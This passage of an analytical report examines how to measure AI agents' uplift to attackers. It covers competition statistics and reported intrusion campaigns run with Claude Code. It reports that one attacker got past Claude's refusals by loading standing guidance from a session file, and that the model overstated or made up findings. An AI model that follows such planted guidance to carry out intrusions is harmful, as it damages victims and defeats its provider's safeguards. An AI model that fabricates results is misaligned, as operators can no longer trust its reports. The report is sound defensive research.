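Teams that barely played could be a larger source of bias. A person who tries one challenge for ten minutes and leaves counts the same as a team that works for three days, whereas an agent keeps going if someone has told it to try everything. Some of the AI teams' advantage may therefore come from persistence. Organisers could publish how many hours each team worked and how many challenges it attempted, then compare teams that made a similar effort. That comparison would measure only part of the uplift, because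 persistence is one of the ways an agent helps.

Rankings by team also don't account for team size. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports finishing in the top four of the human-only contest while playing alone. Organisers should therefore report results per person as well.

### Counts that reward volume

A system that submits a thousand reports can outrank a better hacker who submits fifty. HackerOne has long had two measures that correct for volume. Its *Expanding Reputation* defines Signal as the average reputation per report, up to 7, and Impact as the average reputation per bounty, up to 50. XBOW's published outcomes imply a Signal of about 4.7, excluding duplicates, withdrawn reports and those awaiting review. This is respectable, but it covers reports that had passed through staff review.

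Neither measure includes human time, so successes per operator-hour can't be calculated from them. A bug bounty platform could ask entrants to log the hours they spent choosing targets and checking findings, which would also help show how much volume one operator can handle.

### The same teams before and after

Comparing teams with their own earlier results removes stable differences between them, such as skill and funding. Kearns and colleagues made a similar comparison with picoCTF accounts used in more than one year. Of 800 players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84 percent improved their position relative to the field, compared with 41 percent of the 3,824 who returned after 2023. The researchers suggest that some players may have relied on AI instead of learning.

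That explanation is possible, but a player's relative position is a poor test of it, because nobody's position would change if AI helped everyone equally. The earlier group also returned in 2022, when an expanded set of beginner challenges made results unusual. Most importantly, the researchers did not know which of the later players used AI, so they compared two periods rather than the same people with and without AI.

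Hack The Box could do better with its three years of competition data. In a hypothetical example, some teams add an agent in 2026 and the others do not.

| Teams | Challenges solved in 2025 | Challenges solved in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an agent in 2026 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Did not add one | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 30 points | +10 points |

Teams that adopted agents scored 30 points higher than the other teams in 2026, but they were already 20 points ahead before anyone had an agent, so comparing only the 2026 results would overstate the agents' effect. The adopters improved by 20 points, and the other teams improved by 10 without a registered agent, perhaps because the challenges were easier. Subtracting the other teams' improvement from the adopters' gives an estimated effect of 10 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

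Comparing the improvement of teams that adopted agents with that of teams that didn't assumes that both groups would have improved equally without agents. Researchers can test this by checking whether the two groups improved equally between 2024 and 2025. Even if they did, the adopters might have hired a strong player in the same year they bought an agent, which would make the estimate too high. If the other teams used AI without the researchers knowing, the estimate would be too low. Teams that already solved nearly everything have little room to improve, so researchers should also measure speed or leave those teams out of both groups.

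The number of teams that qualify may be small. If 27 of the 54 teams with agent accounts had also played in 2025 without one, 500 other teams had played in both years, and teams' changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point effect would run from about 2 to 18 points. That interval would suggest that agents help, but it would be too wide to show whether the benefit is small or large.

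Organisers could get stronger evidence by allowing agents on a random half of the challenges, drawn separately for each team, and forbidding them on the rest. Each team would then serve as its own comparison, and some teams would attempt each challenge with an agent and others without. Teams would be tempted to use agents on the forbidden challenges too, so this would work best in a supervised room.

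## What reported intrusion campaigns show about human supervision

Competition organisers know who entered and what they solved, but real intrusions have no entry list, set task or comparison group. Most public knowledge of how criminals and spies supervise agents comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models, and from security companies that find an attacker's files. Their reports contain figures that look like trial results, but what those figures mean depends on who observed each attack, which records they had and what they counted.

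### A criminal who directed the agent throughout

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

Anthropic has described this person's role in different ways. In the August report, it wrote that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic contrasted the same case with a more autonomous one and wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop", directing operations.

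These descriptions can all be true if the criminal set the goals and corrected the agent while the agent chose the steps, as in the steering protocol. But Anthropic published no count of prompts, approvals or hours, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely the criminal supervised the agent. Anthropic also labelled the report's session extracts as simulated, so readers can't count interventions from those either.

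Calculating a rate from the 17 organisations requires knowing how many hours the operator worked. An operator who worked 160 hours that month would have averaged about nine hours per organisation, compared with a little over two for one who worked 40 hours. Anthropic says the attacks would have been harder and slower by hand, which is plausible, but it did not estimate by how much.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

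Anthropic detected a second operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of successful intrusions that the company confirmed. If a handful means four, the group got into about 13 percent of its targets.

Anthropic inferred that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work from the pace of activity, the number of requests and patterns of use. At its peak the operation sent several requests per second, faster than anyone can type. That rate is good evidence that software issued the commands, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because an ordinary network scanner also works at that speed on a person's orders.

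Anthropic also put human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two figures are presumably shares of different totals, since tactical work leaves out the strategic decisions that people made and total effort would include them. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a trial, this arrangement would be close to the gated protocol.

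Anthropic reports human and AI times for two tasks. The human share in the table is human time divided by the sum of human and AI time. Fan-out is one plus the ratio of AI time to human time.

| Work | AI time | Human time | Human share of time | Implied fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 7–121 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 7–73 |

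In the first row, the lowest share comes from the shortest review and the longest run (2 ÷ 242), and the highest from the longest review and the shortest run (10 ÷ 70). It seems more likely that longer runs needed longer reviews, in which case the human share was about 3 to 5 percent and the fan-out about 19 to 31. One person might then have been able to supervise agents working on most or all of the 30 targets at once. However, Anthropic does not say how many operators there were, and the formula gives only an upper limit on fan-out.

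The human share changes with the unit of measurement, even for the same two examples.

| What is counted | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time | 1–14% |
| Actions that Anthropic lists | 2 of 16 (12.5%) and 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Approvals | 100% |

The human share of actions happens to match Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but it depends on how finely Anthropic divided the work. Merging "scans" and "enumerates services" into one action would raise the human share without changing what anyone did. None of these shares measures causal contribution.

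The time estimate is probably too low for the campaign as a whole. If people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort, and effort means time, a four-hour run would have taken 27 to 60 minutes of human work, compared with at most 10 minutes in the first example. The extra time could include choosing targets, writing prompts and building the software that split each attack into smaller tasks.

Supervision time could also include checking Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate every result. Anthropic does not say whether the times in its examples include this work. If an operator spent 10 minutes at the approval gate and another 20 checking results from a four-hour run, fan-out would fall from 25 to 9.

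Outsiders had little evidence with which to check Anthropic's disclosure of the campaign. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed it because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Anthropic shared information privately with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but this only partly addressed the concern. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has since added the campaign. Every technique in the entry cites the same source, so the listing is not independent confirmation.

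The missing indicators would do more to confirm that the intrusions happened than to test the 80 to 90 percent figure. A victim's logs show which commands ran, but usually not whether a person or a model chose them. Check Point Research observes that commands run by AI look enough like skilled human activity to get past current security controls. To test Anthropic's estimate, researchers would need records from the operator's side, such as timestamped prompts and approvals.

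### Records from an attacker's own servers

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that took place between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Its evidence came from servers the attacker had controlled and included 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands run by AI and 34 sessions. Gambit described the attack in a blog post on 24 February and in a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

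That is about 4.9 commands per prompt, or 32 prompts and 156 commands in an average session. If we count prompts and commands together, 83 percent of the events came from the AI. That share is within the range Anthropic gave for the espionage campaign, but the supervision seems to have been very different. The spies' agents worked for hours between approvals. If each command in Mexico took 20 seconds, the operator sent a new prompt after less than two minutes of agent work on average.

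An average can hide long unattended runs. The totals would be the same if 1,000 prompts had each led to one command and the other 88 had each led to about 49. About four fifths of the commands would then have come from long runs, and the operator would have supervised the agent much more like the spies did. We would learn more from the distribution of commands per prompt, together with the time between prompts, than from the average.

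Counting prompts also understates human direction. After Claude refused the first requests, the attacker put guidance in a file that the agent loaded at the start of every session. According to Check Point Research, the agent's later behaviour was consistent with that file, including when it took steps that nobody had asked for in the session. One set of standing instructions may shape thousands of commands without another prompt, so researchers running a trial should log such files as interventions.

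Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) also reports that Claude warned the user about malicious intent before it complied. None of these accounts gives the number of refusals, which would help show how many of the 1,088 prompts were used to get past the model's safeguards and how many to direct the attack.

Check Point Research attributes the campaign to a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. The number of commands per prompt is the same either way, but if three people breached the nine agencies, they achieved a third as much per person as a single operator would have.

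The prompts allow a rough estimate of operator time. If writing each prompt and reading the result took two minutes, the total would be about 36 hours, or four hours per agency. At five minutes each, it would be about 91 hours, or ten per agency. Work the attacker did by hand would add to these totals, as would any sessions run from machines the investigators never found.

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code to work inside the networks and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. GPT-4.1's output then helped to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. But Anthropic's records could show only Claude's part of the work, just as its account of the espionage campaign is based only on Claude usage.

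A provider's partial view of a campaign can bias the estimated AI share in either direction. Suppose a provider sees 100 units of work, 90 by its model and 10 by people. If the attackers did another 40 units by hand, the true AI share is 64 percent instead of 90. If another company's model did those 40 units, the true share is 93 percent. Anthropic argues that its cases probably reflect how attackers use other leading models too, which may be right but doesn't show how much of a particular campaign took place outside Claude.

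### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Even this larger sample may not represent all the banned accounts, because it includes only those with enough detail to classify the techniques involved.

They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It therefore isn't an estimate of uplift, although part of it is a judgement about how much the model helped.

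Most of these people were not directing agents inside a victim's network. Two thirds (560) used Claude to help develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

About 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code. Risk scores did not differ significantly among accounts that used only the chat interface, only the coding agent or only the API (the connection through which other software uses the model). This is surprising if agents add as much to chat assistance as the repeat of RAND's trial suggests.

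One explanation is that the study could compare only people Anthropic had already caught. Suppose 50 of 1,000 malicious chat users do something serious, and 200 of 1,000 malicious agent users do. If Anthropic bans and documents only the serious cases, the 50 and the 200 could have the same average score even though the agent made serious misuse four times as common. To detect that difference, Guru and colleagues would have needed to know how many malicious users of each interface never reached the sample. The groups without Claude Code were also fairly small, at most about 170 accounts together, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

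The attackers' skill was also only weakly related to risk, with a correlation of 0.28 when skill was left out of the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI now performs technical tasks for people who couldn't do them alone. It might also mean that skilled attackers did more of the work without Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

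The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and some low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the scaffold the group built, which let the agent link the stages of an attack and choose its next steps. They also note that MITRE's catalogue has no entry for an agent that acts without human intervention. An analyst who describes an attack only in the catalogue's terms therefore leaves out how closely anyone supervised it.

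The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it if Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones between the two periods. They also saw attackers ask for more help with work inside networks, which supports a real change, but better detection might have made that work more visible too.

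### Autonomy and harm in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which addresses part of the criticism of the earlier disclosure. Its definition of uplift is similar to the one used in trials, but it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth.

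Anthropic's report gives many figures for what attackers did with AI but no measured figures for what they would have done without it. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organisations and got inside at least 14, or a third of them. That is a striking result for one person, but the targets may have been easy, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many an equally determined activist would have breached without AI.

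Anthropic describes attackers who supervised Claude to different degrees. Some used it as a conversational assistant for writing software. Others had it run commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little human input. Summarising the same report, CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) says that humans often oversaw the work instead of carrying it out themselves.

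A single group can supervise different parts of its work in different ways. Anthropic uses a Russian espionage operation as its example of people making each targeting decision, yet the same operation had scheduled jobs that collected stolen data with no human involvement. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations automated its reconnaissance worldwide but kept its hands-on work for victims inside China. Averaging the level of supervision across either group's work would hide these differences. Researchers who classify such cases should rate supervision separately for each task, as is done for each session in a trial.

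In the reported campaigns, people mostly kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Trials with a fixed target and a flag to capture largely leave out these decisions.

Anthropic also warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step, which is evidence against using the AI's share of the work to measure danger. Greater autonomy can lower the cost of each attack and allow more of them, but the damage also depends on which systems the attacker reaches and what those systems hold.

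Check Point Research describes a case in which the AI was less directly involved in the attacks. The operator of Bissa Scanner, a tool for attacking websites in bulk, used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which stolen access was most valuable. The scanner itself was ordinary software, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. It would be wrong to credit all of them to an AI agent or to ignore the AI's help in keeping the scanner working. Claims Journal mentions a small group that, according to Amazon, broke into more than 600 firewall devices with the help of widely available AI tools. In both cases, the number of victims doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

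### Which campaigns come to light

Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Without those figures, nobody can calculate what proportion of attackers leave agents unattended, or what proportion succeed.

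All the operations in Check Point Research's digest became known because the attackers made mistakes or an AI provider noticed them, not through the victims' own defences. Attackers who run models on their own machines and keep their servers secure are therefore largely missing from the evidence. Attackers who use stolen accounts are also harder to count, because one person may appear as several customers and the attacker's activity may look like the legitimate owner's.

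Providers may be more likely to detect the more autonomous campaigns. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the espionage attack eventually triggered detection, and an operator who sends a few careful requests a day gives a provider less to notice. Suppose that 1,000 operations are closely supervised and 100 are nearly autonomous. If providers catch 2 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, they will know of 20 closely supervised operations and 30 nearly autonomous ones. Nearly autonomous operations would then make up 60 percent of known cases but 9 percent of all cases.

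The bias could also go the other way. An agent that fails quickly against a well-defended target may leave little to report, and a provider that confirms only a handful of intrusions may have missed others. Criminals who brag or leave servers exposed may supervise less carefully than those who don't. We don't know how large these effects are, so the reported cases can show that a way of working exists but not how common it is.

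### What the attackers would have done without AI

Even a complete and accurate record of a campaign would show only the success rate with AI, and measuring uplift also requires the success rate without it. The espionage group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, according to Anthropic, so it would probably have broken into some of its targets anyway. Suppose it would have broken into 3 of 30 targets without AI and broke into 4 with it. AI then raised its success rate by only about 3 percentage points. But if the group would have needed 20 people without AI and needed only 4 with it, intrusions per person rose from 0.15 to 1, nearly sevenfold.

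Anthropic's claim that one operator can now match a whole team is about this second kind of gain. The claim is consistent with the long unattended runs in the espionage campaign, but the company did not measure how many people the same work would have taken without AI. Estimates by experienced investigators are useful, especially if several make them independently before they learn that AI was involved, but they are still estimates of a hypothetical campaign.

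For a few groups, investigators could use past campaigns as a rough baseline. Anthropic says its Russian case is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the past, such groups used a tool until defenders learned to detect it and then had to build another. The operators in the 2026 case had agents that checked for detection and rebuilt the tools automatically. Security companies that followed the group before 2025 could compare how many days the group took to replace a detected tool then and now. The comparison would still mix the effect of AI with changes in the group's staff, budget and targets, and a state at war may have increased all three.
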